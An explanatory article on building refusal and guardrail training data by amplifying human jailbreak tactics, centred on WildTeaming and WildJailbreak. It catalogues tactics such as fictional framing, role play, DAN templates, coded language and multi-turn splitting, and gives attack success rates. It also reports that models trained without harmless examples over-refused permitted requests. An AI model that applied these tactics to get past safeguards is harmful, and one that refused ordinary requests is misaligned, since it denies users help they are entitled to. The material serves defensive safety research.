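# Seeding synthetic safety data with attack tactics discovered by people

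## What seeding is and why safety teams do it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous amounts of text, some of it about poisons, fraud and malware. Before release, developers give a model safety training so that it declines to help with such things, but users have kept finding ways around it. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a safety-trained model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. For instance, the user might present the request as dialogue in a novel. The trick inside the jailbreak, here the fictional framing, is called a tactic, and anyone can reuse it with other requests.

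Safety teams collect the jailbreaks that people invent and train models to resist them. People invent jailbreaks slowly, though, and training needs tens of thousands of examples, so many teams give some human attacks to a language model and have it write the rest. The human-made tactic or prompt is the seed, the model that writes the new examples is the generator, and turning a few seeds into many examples is amplification. Amplification fills a training set with little human effort, but it is less clear whether the new examples keep what was new in the human attacks or drift towards patterns the generator usually produces.

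### How a model learns to refuse

In refusal training, developers pair each prompt with the answer they want, then adjust the model to make that answer more probable, word by word, given the prompt. This method is called supervised fine-tuning. They pair a request for a phishing email with a refusal. They pair a harmless request that looks similar, such as how to recognise a phishing email, with a proper answer, because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse anything with "phishing" in it.

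Attackers can also supply training data by comparing replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) showed each attacker two replies per turn and had the attacker pick the more harmful one. They used those choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness, then used reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards high-scoring replies.

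Ideas about what makes a good refusal have changed since then. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) drops the yes-or-no decision about the prompt and rewards the model for safe and useful answers, with a penalty that grows with the severity of the harm. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), training answers are meant to refuse clearly and redirect the user to a legitimate alternative. The prompts have changed less. A third of the default mix in *Safety Mid-Training* comes from WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic jailbreaks from 2024, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 49,965 WildJailbreak examples in the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model released in 2025. Any changes the generator made to the human attacks in 2024 are therefore still present in the training data of new models.

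A guardrail is a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers for harm. It is trained on examples paired with labels, whereas refusal training pairs them with model answers. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small open model on 86,759 items to judge whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Guardrails also need harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a guardrail trained on more than 1.19 million samples, gives the example of pairing a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that the classifier does not treat the verb "make" as a sign of harm.

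Neither kind of training is enough if it uses only plain requests. Researchers call a request asked directly "vanilla" and the same request wrapped in jailbreak tactics "adversarial". *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) compares two fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one trained on general data without refusals and the other on the same data with vanilla safety pairs added. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the model gives the harmful answer. Adding the pairs cut the ASR from 59.1% to 1.9% on vanilla requests, but only from 71.0% to 57.5% on adversarial ones.

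Guardrails show the same gap. On the test set that Rao and colleagues built, Meta's Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 85.6 on vanilla prompts and 46.1 on adversarial ones. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. WildGuard scored 85.5 on the adversarial prompts, and 77.1 when trained without the synthetic adversarial examples. Those test prompts came from the same generation process as the training data, so part of the 8-point difference may come from training on prompts with a similar style.

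### People and models as attackers

Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. The standard early example of doing this with hired people is a study by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters, and gathered 38,961 attacks. Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At those rates, wages for the whole dataset come to roughly $58,000 to $74,000, which an AI company could afford, although this leaves out pay for the staff who designed the task and checked the results. Ganguli and colleagues still called the approach "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale.

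The expense looks worse because the attacks it bought were limited in variety. About 50 workers produced some 80% of them. Because the task paid by the piece, some workers reused one template, asking for an insult for group X that starts with letter Y and changing only X and Y. Nobody tried to get malicious code out of the models, which had trained partly on Python. Anthropic's own staff, attacking the models informally, found that they could get harmful text by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the released data. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey of the field, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) likewise credit people with creative attacks but warn that crowdsourced ones can be templated and that relying on human work limits how many a team can afford. The value of human red teaming seems to lie in a fairly small number of ideas,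 and paying for more hours is an unreliable way to get more of them.

A team can instead give a model a list of harms, which avoids recruiting workers or reading chat logs. GPT-4 wrote the 50,050 vanilla harmful prompts in WildJailbreak this way, working from 13 risk categories. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guardrail project at Ant Group, starts without example prompts and gives 74 open models the definitions of 160 risks in user queries, for up to 11,840 model-and-risk combinations. But a description of a harm contains no trick for getting past a refusal, so the prompts tend to be direct unless the instructions ask for something else. They also tend to be alike. *SingGuard-NSFA* deletes near-duplicates and, in the second round of generation, balances the sample so that no single model dominates, which suggests that the team expected this repetition.

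Synthetic prompts also differ from what users type. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not match natural human input, and one of their tests supports this. About 2% of their training set consisted of in-the-wild prompts, 1,888 in all, taken from real conversations of users who had not been hired to attack a model. Without those prompts, WildGuard's F1 score fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test set that also consists of real users' prompts. ToxicChat tests ordinary traffic more than inventive jailbreaks, so the result is weak evidence about new tactics, but it does show that tens of thousands of synthetic examples did not make up for the missing real ones.

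### The pipeline

Seeding tries to get the ideas from people and the volume from a machine. The details vary a good deal between systems, and some leave out a step, but the usual order is this:

1. Collect attacks that people wrote.
2. Extract the tactics, separating each trick from the harmful request it carried.
3. Amplify: give the generator the tactics, or the original prompts, and have it write new ones.
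4. Filter out the failures. The WildTeaming team used one classifier to drop prompts that had wandered off the topic and another to drop those that had lost their harmful content. SingGuard-NSFA discards a prompt when a second model disagrees with the generator about whether it is harmful.
5. Pair what remains with answers, or with labels if the product is a guardrail. In WildJailbreak each harmful adversarial prompt received the refusal already written for its vanilla counterpart, while GPT-3.5 wrote ordinary answers for the harmless ones.
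6. Train, then test on attacks that were not in the training data.

Original tactics can be lost before training starts. Extraction keeps only what the extracting model recognises as a trick. A filter that requires two models to agree may remove the strangest attacks first, because it cannot distinguish an attack disguised well enough to fool the labelling model from a mislabelled harmless prompt.

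Amplification takes three forms: paraphrase, mutation and composition. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot has been told never to reveal the recipe for the house sauce, and a customer gets it by asking for a short story in which an old cook dictates the recipe to her apprentice. That prompt is the seed, and fictional framing is the tactic. Paraphrase changes the words but keeps the tactic, so the generator might write a prompt about a retired chef reading the recipe to his grandson. Mutation changes part of the attack, for example by asking for a museum label instead of a story or by translating the prompt into Portuguese. After several rounds of mutation, the prompt may no longer rely on fiction at all. Composition combines several tactics in one request, such as asking for the cook's story, claiming that the owner has approved it, and telling the chatbot to reply only in a table.

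Suppose the chatbot is trained on all of these and customers then use it again. A customer who replaces the cook with a ship's captain is using new wording. A customer who joins the story to a request for a rhyming answer is using a new combination, if the training data had each of those only separately. A customer who discovers that the chatbot will correct a deliberately wrong version of the recipe has found a new tactic, which isn't derived from any of the seeds.

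Paraphrase can supply unlimited new wordings, and composition can supply more new combinations than any red team could match. WildTeaming mined its seeds from chat logs and found 5,688 distinct clusters of tactics, which allow more than 16 million pairs, not counting larger combinations. But none of those pairs contains a new tactic. Mutation might produce one, but only if the generator can come up with it from its own training.

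### Where the human tactics come from

Paid red teams are the oldest source of attack tactics. Public chat logs are the largest. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat contain real conversations, including some in which users tried hard to get around a refusal. Jailbreak communities trade finished templates. The best known is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character who supposedly has no restrictions. Competitions offer prizes for breaking a particular model under set rules. A company that runs a guardrail can also watch its live traffic for new attacks. The system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) collects at least 30 examples of a new technique, then uses a model to derive rewriting rules from them.

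These sources differ in how many tactics their prompts use. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports that GPT-4 counted an average of 1.77 tactics per prompt in a sample from HH-RLHF, the public collection that includes Anthropic's red-team attacks, compared with 6.26 in the chat logs and 6.57 in the DAN templates. The comparison favors the logs, because the WildTeaming team had already filtered them to keep only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. Still, the filter alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than three to one, and the DAN templates show a similar gap. People who want the answer for themselves appear to combine more tactics than people paid per task.

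### Two predictions

The optimistic view of seeding, which we call the coverage prediction, is that new jailbreaks largely reword and recombine old tactics, so a large amplified set will cover most of them. A model trained on that set should then resist held-out attacks (attacks kept out of training and used only for testing) nearly as well as familiar ones. The flattening prediction is that the generator rewrites the seeds in its own style, so the training set grows without becoming more varied. Defences would then be strong against the generator's prompts but weak against a person with a new idea, and adding a few new human seeds would improve them much more than further amplification, which would barely help.

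Practitioners' reports offer support for each view. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, emerging techniques typically put a familiar harmful intent into an unfamiliar form. The harm is recycled, but the new form gets it past the guardrail. The paper's example, rewriting requests in classical Chinese, could well count as a new tactic for a system that had never encountered it. On the other side, *Steering Beyond the Support* starts from the observation that real jailbreaks evolve and often fall outside a fixed training set, where defences built on that set fail. Both views could be right if amplified data holds up against new wording and new combinations but fails against new tactics.

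Telling these apart requires a test that withholds whole tactics, which is difficult with the popular datasets. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, shares a source of conversations with WildJailbreak, so a detector trained on the first and tested on the second may benefit from a familiar style. To check for this, the paper tested its detector on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that had very little phrasing in common with the training set and, according to the paper, used attack strategies absent from that set. The detector's score dropped only modestly, which is decent evidence that it can handle new wording. The claim about absent strategies is harder to accept. The paper's list of those strategies includes fictional framing, and Rao and colleagues made the adversarial part of WildGuardMix with the WildTeaming method, sampling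 two to seven mined tactics per prompt as WildJailbreak does.

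## WildTeaming: mining tactics from chat logs and combining them

WildTeaming, the method behind WildJailbreak, comes from researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities. Its mining stage uses GPT-4 to list the tactics in jailbreaks that real users wrote. In the composition stage, a generator combines a few of those tactics with a plain harmful request to produce a new jailbreak.

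### Mining the chat logs

The team took the single-turn conversations (one message, one answer) in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. Some flagged messages are plain requests with no tactic. To remove these, the team sent each message to Tulu2-7B, a small open model with light safety training, and kept it only if Llama Guard classified the new answer as harmful. Even light safety training should stop a plain request, so a message that gets a harmful answer probably contains a tactic. This left 16,854 prompts.

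Some of the 16,854 prompts that passed the filter probably contain no tactic, because models sometimes answer plain harmful requests. Elsewhere, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Tulu 2 data answered 20.8% of such requests.

Members of the team then read about 200 of the prompts and identified and defined 35 tactics. Some are well-known jailbreak tricks, such as replacing the harmful words with code words, or asking for one answer from a good chatbot and another from an evil one. Others, such as asking politely or adding irrelevant instructions, are hard to call tricks. The example of irrelevant instructions is from a user who asked for a very long story with a lot of dialogue, and who may simply have wanted that kind of story.

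GPT-4 analyzed the remaining jailbreaks. For each, it wrote the plain request behind the jailbreak, then compared the two and named every tactic that turned the request into the jailbreak. It quoted the passage where each tactic appeared and gave a reason. It could add tactics to the list of 35, with a definition, but only if nothing similar was already there. The additions included putting a content warning before the harmful part, claiming that the victim has consented, and hiding the harm in a joke.

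This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics, many of them the same trick under different names. To merge these, the team turned each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then clustered definitions with a similarity of about 0.75 or more, on a scale where identical texts score 1. This gave 5,688 clusters, with an average of 18.5 mentions each.

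The number of clusters depends heavily on the threshold, and some of the published examples are grouped oddly. A cluster named for playing a character who breaks rules also contains threats to shut the model down, which most people would call a different tactic. Fictional framing appears in several clusters. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) took tactics from the same collection that had worked against one model and grouped them into nine families. The 5,688 clusters are better read as a detailed catalogue of variants than as separate ideas.

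### Comparing the sources

The team also labelled other collections of attacks in the same way. One came from PAIR, a method in which a model writes an attack and revises it based on the target's response until it works. PAIR doesn't start from human jailbreaks, so its attacks give a rough idea of the tactics a model produces unaided. We calculated the values in the last column below.

| Source | Prompts | Tactic mentions | Clusters | Clusters per 100 prompts |
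|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chat logs | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 34 |
| WildChat only | 8,981 | 62,218 | 3,903 | 43 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M only | 7,873 | 43,220 | 2,526 | 32 |
| DAN templates | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 77 |
| PAIR | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 41 |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 884 | 66 | 13 |

The chat logs have 86 times as many clusters as HH-RLHF, but they also have 34 times as many prompts. Dividing clusters by prompts would understate the variety of the larger collections, because a collection repeats itself more as it grows. A fair comparison would draw 500 prompts at random from each source.

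DAN, PAIR and HH-RLHF are close enough in size to compare directly. The DAN templates, which people wrote and traded, have three times as many clusters as PAIR. They also have one cluster for every 8.6 tactic mentions, against one for every 11.4 in PAIR, even though a larger sample should contain more repetition. People in jailbreak communities therefore seem to produce more varied tactics than a model working alone, which is a good reason to seed synthetic data with their tactics. Human authorship alone isn't enough, though, since the HH-RLHF crowdworkers produced less variety than PAIR did.

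The two chat logs seem to have only about 740 clusters in common, since their separate counts add up to 6,429, which is 741 more than the combined count. Either users invent many rare tricks, or the clustering splits common tricks into many small groups.

An appendix on the frequency of tactics gives some support to each explanation. The 20 largest clusters make up only a small fraction of the total, which the team takes as a sign of diversity. But the most common themes across all clusters are familiar, such as role play, coded language and fictional characters. Small clusters tend to appear in the same prompts as large ones, including fictional justifications and very detailed instructions. When a rare tactic nearly always appears with a common one, it is hard to tell which of them got past the refusal.

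The skew is obvious with broader categories. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts dialogues from a human red-teaming challenge into seven jailbreak families, and one family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appears in 51.0% of the dialogues. The figure doesn't carry over exactly to chat users, who are different people from the challenge participants. Still, half of all attacks could easily share one basic idea even when a fine-grained count finds thousands of clusters.

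### Human tactics that never reach the generator

Mining starts with flagged chats, so it may miss a jailbreak that evades the moderation tool. WildTeaming reduced this risk by including a conversation if either the user's message or the model's answer was flagged. An attack is still missed if the tool flags neither, which might happen when the user writes in a code and asks for the answer in the same code.

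The Tulu2-7B filter probably removes some clever attacks along with the plain requests that the model refused. An attack that needs a capable model, such as one with a cipher to decode, can work on GPT-4 but fail on a 7-billion-parameter model that can't follow the instructions.

Reading only single turns excludes every attack that a user builds up over several messages, which is a large omission. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests for malicious code, some in one message and some split into harmless-looking steps across a conversation. GPT-4o's rejection rate was 45.0 percentage points lower on the split requests, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, had a rate 54.1 points lower. These results show that the method works, but the conversations were synthetic, so they provide little evidence of how often real users attack this way.

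GPT-4's labelling also loses detail. The instruction to avoid near-duplicates makes GPT-4 more likely to file an unusual attack under the closest existing label, which reduces a user's invention to a name and a one-sentence definition. WildTeaming does keep the copied passages, and the composition prompt can include a few as examples, so some of the original wording survives.

WildTeaming makes its largest cut to the mined tactics when it builds the training set. For the adversarial harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, it samples tactics only from the 500 most frequent of the 5,688 clusters, which reduces the number of possible pairs from more than 16 million to about 125,000. Mislabelled tactics tend to end up in tiny clusters, so this was probably a sensible way to avoid them, but it also excludes tricks that only one or two people have thought of.

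Sampling may have helped the less common tactics within the top 500. If every cluster had an equal chance of being chosen, and prompts averaged 4.5 tactics (the middle of the range of two to seven), each cluster would have supplied a tactic for about 745 of the 82,728 prompts. The tactic ranked 400th would then have appeared about as often as role play.

### Composing new attacks

To write an attack, WildTeaming draws a random set of tactics T and gives it to the generator together with a plain harmful request P. In the notation of *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, the adversarial prompt AP is a sample from the generator's output given those two inputs:

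$$AP \sim M_{\text{attack}}(\cdot \mid P; T)$$

WildTeaming used Mixtral-8×7B, an open model from Mistral, as the generator in its attack experiments, and used both Mixtral and GPT-4 for the WildJailbreak dataset. It instructed the generator to use as many of the tactics as possible, keep the harmful request exactly the same, and write coherent, fluent text.

These instructions allow the generator to skip a tactic that doesn't fit the request and to add tricks of its own. The team notes that the sampled tactics do not always appear in the finished prompt. A prompt labelled with five human tactics may therefore contain three of them and two that Mixtral tends to use. Asking for fluent text probably also makes the stranger human attacks less likely to appear, since some of them rely on broken formatting or odd spelling.

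WildJailbreak has a recognisable style. The phrase "you are a" occurs 15,371 times in its 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts, "remember this is" 7,272 times and "a world where" 6,485 times, even after the team thinned out prompts with common openings such as "Imagine" and "As a". People also write "you are a" in jailbreaks, so the counts alone don't establish that the style comes from the generator. Counting the same phrases in the 16,854 human prompts would help to settle this. The team warns that the data may inherit the styles of the models that wrote it.

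The two filtering classifiers then check each draft. The off-topic pruner checks whether the draft contradicts the plain request. The low-risk pruner checks that the draft is still harmful. The team trained the low-risk pruner on 16,272 prompts, most of them labelled by GPT-4, and used a GPT-4 label only when four differently worded checks agreed. If a draft fails either test, WildTeaming discards it and starts again with a new set of tactics.

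Because of these restarts, a tactic that often hides the harm from the low-risk pruner will appear less often in the finished data than among the sampled tactics.

### Measuring diversity

The ordinary attack success rate (ASR) requires only one successful attack per request, so a method can reach 100% by using the same trick every time. Such repetitive attacks are of little use as training data. WildTeaming therefore counted how many different successful attacks a method could find for the same request.

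Their main measure gives the method c tries per request. ASR@i is the share of requests for which it finds at least i distinct successes, where two attacks count as distinct if their embedding similarity is below 0.75. The final score averages this over every i from 1 to n:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_c^{\times n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{ASR}_c^{@i}$$

The team used 30 tries and n = 5. Suppose a method attacks four requests and finds five distinct successes for a phishing request, three for a malware request, one for a fraud request and none for a request to write threats. It found at least one success for three of the four requests, so ASR@1 is 75%. ASR@2 and ASR@3 are 50%, and ASR@4 and ASR@5 are 25%. The average of the five is 45%. It is quicker to count the successes, up to five per request. The method found 9 out of a possible 20, which is also 45%.

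A companion measure averages the number of tries needed to reach one through five distinct successes. The team also reported the average similarity among the first five successes for a request and among all successes across all requests, as well as the number of tactic clusters in the successful attacks.

The team used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows the results against Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to mutate jailbreaks written by people.

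| Measure | WildTeaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with at least one success | 93.1% | 94.3% | 89.3% |
| ASR×5 | 88.1% | 59.5% | 19.4% |
| Similarity, first five successes | 0.722 | 0.790 | 0.972 |
| Similarity, all successes | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.969 |
| Tactic clusters | 55 | 27 | 36 |

WildTeaming and PAIR are about equally good at finding one attack, but WildTeaming finds 4.4 distinct attacks per request out of a possible five, while PAIR finds three and AutoDAN about one. WildTeaming also needs fewer tries than PAIR, 9.3 on average compared with 14.8. Its lead over PAIR in ASR×5 shrinks from 28.6 points on Vicuna to 15.2 on GPT-4 and 4.6 on GPT-3.5.

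### How much variety the scores show

The preprint of *WILDTEAMING at Scale* claims "up to 4.6x" more diverse and successful attacks than earlier methods. The abstract in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, says only "more diverse". WildTeaming's published ASR×5 scores are at most 4.5 times those of the earlier methods. That maximum is against AutoDAN, which can't score above 20% if it never finds a second distinct attack. Against PAIR, the maximum is 1.5 times.

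WildTeaming's lead over PAIR is also partly due to the 0.75 similarity threshold. The first five successful attacks have an average similarity of 0.722 for WildTeaming, just under the threshold, and 0.790 for PAIR, just over it, so a typical pair of attacks counts as two for WildTeaming but one for PAIR. The 0.068 difference in similarity is real, but much less dramatic than the gap between 88.1 and 59.5.

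Across all successes, the difference nearly disappears (0.527 and 0.530). But this measure mostly compares attacks on different requests, so the similar scores don't show that the two methods share a narrow style, even though both used Mixtral to write their attacks. If a method found five successes for each of the 159 requests, only about 0.5% of all pairs would share a request. A prompt about malware differs from one about ivory smuggling whatever tactic it uses, and both methods worked from the same 159 requests.

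Comparing attacks on the same request is more informative about tactics. *X-Teaming* (2025), which describes a system for multi-turn attacks, compares three random successful attacks for each of 40 harmful behaviours. This still measures differences in the text, so two stories with different characters can have low similarity even if they rely on the same fictional framing.

The remaining measure is the number of tactic clusters, which is 55 for WildTeaming and 27 for PAIR. This seems to be the most direct measure, but it can be high even when the attacks are nearly identical. AutoDAN's successful attacks have a similarity of 0.969, yet they contain 36 clusters, more than PAIR's. A long template can hold many tactics, so a method can get a high count by repeating one prompt 159 times.

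The figure of 55 is also surprising given how the attacks were generated. For every attack in this experiment, the generator received one fixed tactic and three drawn at random from a collection with 5,688 clusters. WildTeaming succeeded on about 148 requests, so even one success for each makes about 444 random draws. If the rewriting had preserved those tactics, the successful attacks should contain tactics from hundreds of clusters.

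Some of the shortfall may come from how the team counted clusters. PAIR has 162 clusters in the comparison of sources and only 27 here, a bigger drop than the smaller number of prompts would explain, so the team may have used a coarser count here. But the shortfall would also be expected if Mixtral turned many different human tactics into a few familiar ones. This result is the paper's closest test of the flattening prediction, and it gives the prediction some support but doesn't settle it. A better test would check how many of the tactics given to the generator were still recognisable in each finished prompt.

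Single attacks also succeed less often than the headline figures suggest, because those figures allow many tries per request. When Zymet and colleagues reran WildTeaming's random composition with one tactic per attack and without the low-risk pruner, 25.2% of single attempts worked on Mistral-7B and 8.8% on the newer Llama-3-70B.

### Pruning, the fixed tactic and the number of tactics

The team tested its design choices on 41 other HarmBench requests, again with Vicuna-7B as the target. The results for the two pruners were:

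| Pruning | Tries to first success | ASR×5 | Similarity, first five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 83.4% | 0.714 |
| Off-topic only | 2.95 | 83.9% | 0.715 |
| Low-risk only | 2.62 | 85.9% | 0.731 |
| Both | 2.46 | 86.8% | 0.731 |

All four versions found at least one successful attack for 39 of the 41 requests, so pruning did not make more requests vulnerable. It saved tries because the target no longer received drafts that were unlikely to work. The low-risk pruner saved more tries than the off-topic one. The low-risk pruner also made the successful attacks slightly more alike, raising the similarity from 0.714 to 0.731. With only 41 requests, a change that small could be chance, though a filter that removes the best-disguised drafts would be expected to have this effect.

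The fixed tactic made a larger difference. In the main experiment, every WildTeaming attack included a request that the model begin its answer with a particular cooperative sentence. The team chose this tactic because PAIR's instructions mention it, so leaving it out would have put WildTeaming at a disadvantage. On the 41 requests, replacing one of four random tactics with the fixed one raised ASR×5 from 80.5% to 86.8% but reduced the number of tactic clusters in the attacks from 38 to 31.

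The fixed tactic increased the number of distinct successes but reduced the number of tactics among them, so a team that wanted varied training data rather than the highest attack score would leave it out. The description of how the team built WildJailbreak mentions only random sampling, so the loss of variety seems to affect the comparison with PAIR and not the training set. Even without the fixed tactic, WildTeaming scored well above PAIR's 56.1% on the same requests.

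Combining tactics made attacks more successful, at least against a weak target, but the benefit stopped at about four tactics. With random tactics only, ASR×5 rose from 65.4% for one tactic to 74.6% for two and 80.5% for four, then stayed just below 80% for five and six. Some WildJailbreak prompts received seven. The benefit may stop at about four because the generator starts dropping tactics when it has too many to fit into one prompt.

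### A smaller menu of tactics: MoCHA

Other teams have since borrowed the idea of giving a generator random tactics. Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, used it to train coding models to refuse requests for malware. They drew 17 jailbreak strategies from WildTeaming, a survey of attacks and their own ideas, including claiming authority, reverse psychology and deliberate typos.

Their pipeline started with 387 short phrases describing kinds of malware, which DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, expanded into 1,821 plain harmful requests. For each request, the generator was given five of the 17 strategies, chosen at random, and wrote up to three single-turn jailbreaks, for a total of 5,430. It also wrote 3,601 conversations that split a harmful task into smaller steps, about half of them with jailbreak strategies added.

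There are 6,188 ways to choose five strategies from 17, so the generator rarely received the same combination twice. But every prompt still drew on the same 17 descriptions, plus whatever DeepSeek-R1 added. WildTeaming narrowed thousands of clusters to 500, and MoCHA narrowed those to 17 strategies.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models on this data and tested them on familiar kinds of malware and on logic bombs (malicious code that waits for a trigger), which they had kept out of training. The average rejection rate rose by about 28 percentage points on the familiar kinds, about 23 on logic bombs, and 19.7 on four public sets of malicious coding requests.

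The small gap between 28 and 23 suggests that what the models learned carries over to a new kind of harm. It is weaker evidence that it carries over to new tactics, because the prompts for logic bombs, the type of malware Zhou and colleagues held out, came from the same generator and used the same 17 strategies as the training data.

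## What training on WildJailbreak changed in a model

The WildTeaming team fine-tuned a small model on WildJailbreak, then attacked it with prompts from their own generators and with jailbreak templates people had written. Comparing the two results gives a rough idea of how well training on generated versions of human tactics protects a model against jailbreaks people wrote themselves.

### The four parts of the dataset

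WildJailbreak pairs 261,534 prompts with answers. Some prompts are harmful and others only look harmful, and both kinds come in vanilla and adversarial versions.

| Part | Pairs | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 (refusals) |
| Vanilla harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 (refusals reused from the vanilla part) |
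| Adversarial harmless | 78,706 | Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |

The team generated the vanilla harmful prompts by showing GPT-4 five hand-collected examples for each risk category, then deleted near-duplicates and anything a classifier labeled harmless. The vanilla harmless prompts either use alarming words in a harmless sense, as in a question about hacking through a jungle, or cover a sensitive subject innocently. The adversarial prompts are vanilla ones rewritten with two to seven mined tactics. People supplied those tactics and some sample requests, but models wrote the training prompts.

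Reusing the refusals saved money and may also have improved the training, because a refusal written for the vanilla request addresses the harm without mentioning the disguise. In the restaurant example, the chatbot would learn to give the same answer to a customer who asks for the sauce recipe and to one who asks for a story about an old cook reciting it.

The adversarial harmless prompts use the same kinds of disguise but contain nothing harmful. They also use the same phrases. "You are a" occurs 17,159 times in this part, more often than in the adversarial harmful part, so a model can't learn to treat the phrase as a sign of harm.

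### The experiment

The team started from Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and a general training set called Tulu2Mix. Some responses in Tulu2Mix refused a request and then complied with it, so the team deleted every example with typical refusal wording. They then added 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each part, to the roughly 300,000 that remained.

They compared the result with three baselines, all trained from the same Llama model. One used the original Tulu2Mix, one used the version without refusals, and one used that version plus existing public safety data (HH-RLHF, the similar Safe-RLHF, and the DAN collection of human jailbreaks). The table gives the ASR on plain HarmBench requests, on DAN templates filled with HarmBench requests, and on WildJailbreak's own test set.

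| Training data | HarmBench | DAN | WildJailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu2Mix | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% |
| Tulu2Mix without refusals | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Without refusals, plus public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% |
| Without refusals, plus WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% |

Training on WildJailbreak greatly lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on all three tests without making the model noticeably less helpful. The model refused 1.6% of harmless adversarial prompts, the same share as the model trained on the original Tulu2Mix. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 6.29 out of 10, compared with 5.84 for the model trained on Tulu2Mix without refusals. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, was 74.6%, compared with 75.9% for that model.

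The HarmBench column covers only the standard requests. On the full test, which also includes requests for copyrighted text and requests that come with a passage of context, the ASR fell from 54.4% without safety data to 9.1% with it. The remaining ASR was highest for copyright requests, at 20.0%.

The public safety data did surprisingly badly, and even raised the ASR on plain requests. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* offers a plausible explanation. HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF pair a better answer with a worse one, but the better answer can still be bad to train on. Since WildJailbreak also had better answers, comparing it with the public data is a weak test of the mined tactics.

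In an extra run reported in the appendix, a model trained on the general data plus only the DAN collection had an ASR of 27.3% on the DAN test and 68.3% on the WildJailbreak test. Training on DAN's human-written templates therefore gave less protection against such templates than training on WildJailbreak did, even though the DAN training and test prompts came from the same collection. It gave almost no protection against the synthetic attacks. The DAN collection is small and repetitive compared with WildJailbreak, so this is a point in favour of amplification, though differences in the answers may again be part of the reason.

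All of these models are now outdated. Even in 2024, Llama 3 8B had an ASR of 14.8% on the WildJailbreak test without training on the dataset, so a team starting from a newer model would have much less to gain. The comparisons between training sets probably apply to newer models better than the size of the improvements does.

### Removing parts of the dataset

The team also trained models on selected parts of WildJailbreak. The last column shows how often each model refused harmless adversarial prompts.

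| Parts used | HarmBench ASR | DAN ASR | WildJailbreak test ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Vanilla only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

Vanilla training almost eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the DAN templates still worked 43.7% of the time. The model given adversarial training refused nearly all the disguised requests in the WildJailbreak test but answered a fifth of the undisguised HarmBench requests. It had apparently learned to base its refusals on signs of a jailbreak as well as on harm.

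Models trained without harmless examples became far too cautious. The model trained only on harmful prompts refused 54.4% of harmless adversarial prompts.

Surprisingly, training on harmless examples made the models much better at refusing the human jailbreaks in DAN. The harmful-only model had an ASR of 36.7% on DAN even though it refused too much, against 14.0% for the model trained on all four parts. Among the models trained only on adversarial data, leaving out the harmless half raised the ASR on DAN from 16.0% to 44.3%.

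The likely reason is that a model trained only on harmful prompts can succeed by refusing anything that sounds like a jailbreak written by Mixtral or GPT-4. This rule works almost perfectly on the WildJailbreak test, where models trained this way had the lowest ASRs of all, but DAN templates sound different. When half the prompts in the generators' style are harmless, the rule stops working during training, and the model has to use the content of the request. A team that wants to avoid training a model to refuse its generator's style should amplify harmless prompts along with harmful ones, and should not rely on a test set from the same generator to reveal the problem.

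### How much data was needed

To study the effect of the amount of WildJailbreak data, the team halved the general data to 150,000 examples and added 2,000 to 60,000 WildJailbreak examples, drawn evenly from its four parts.

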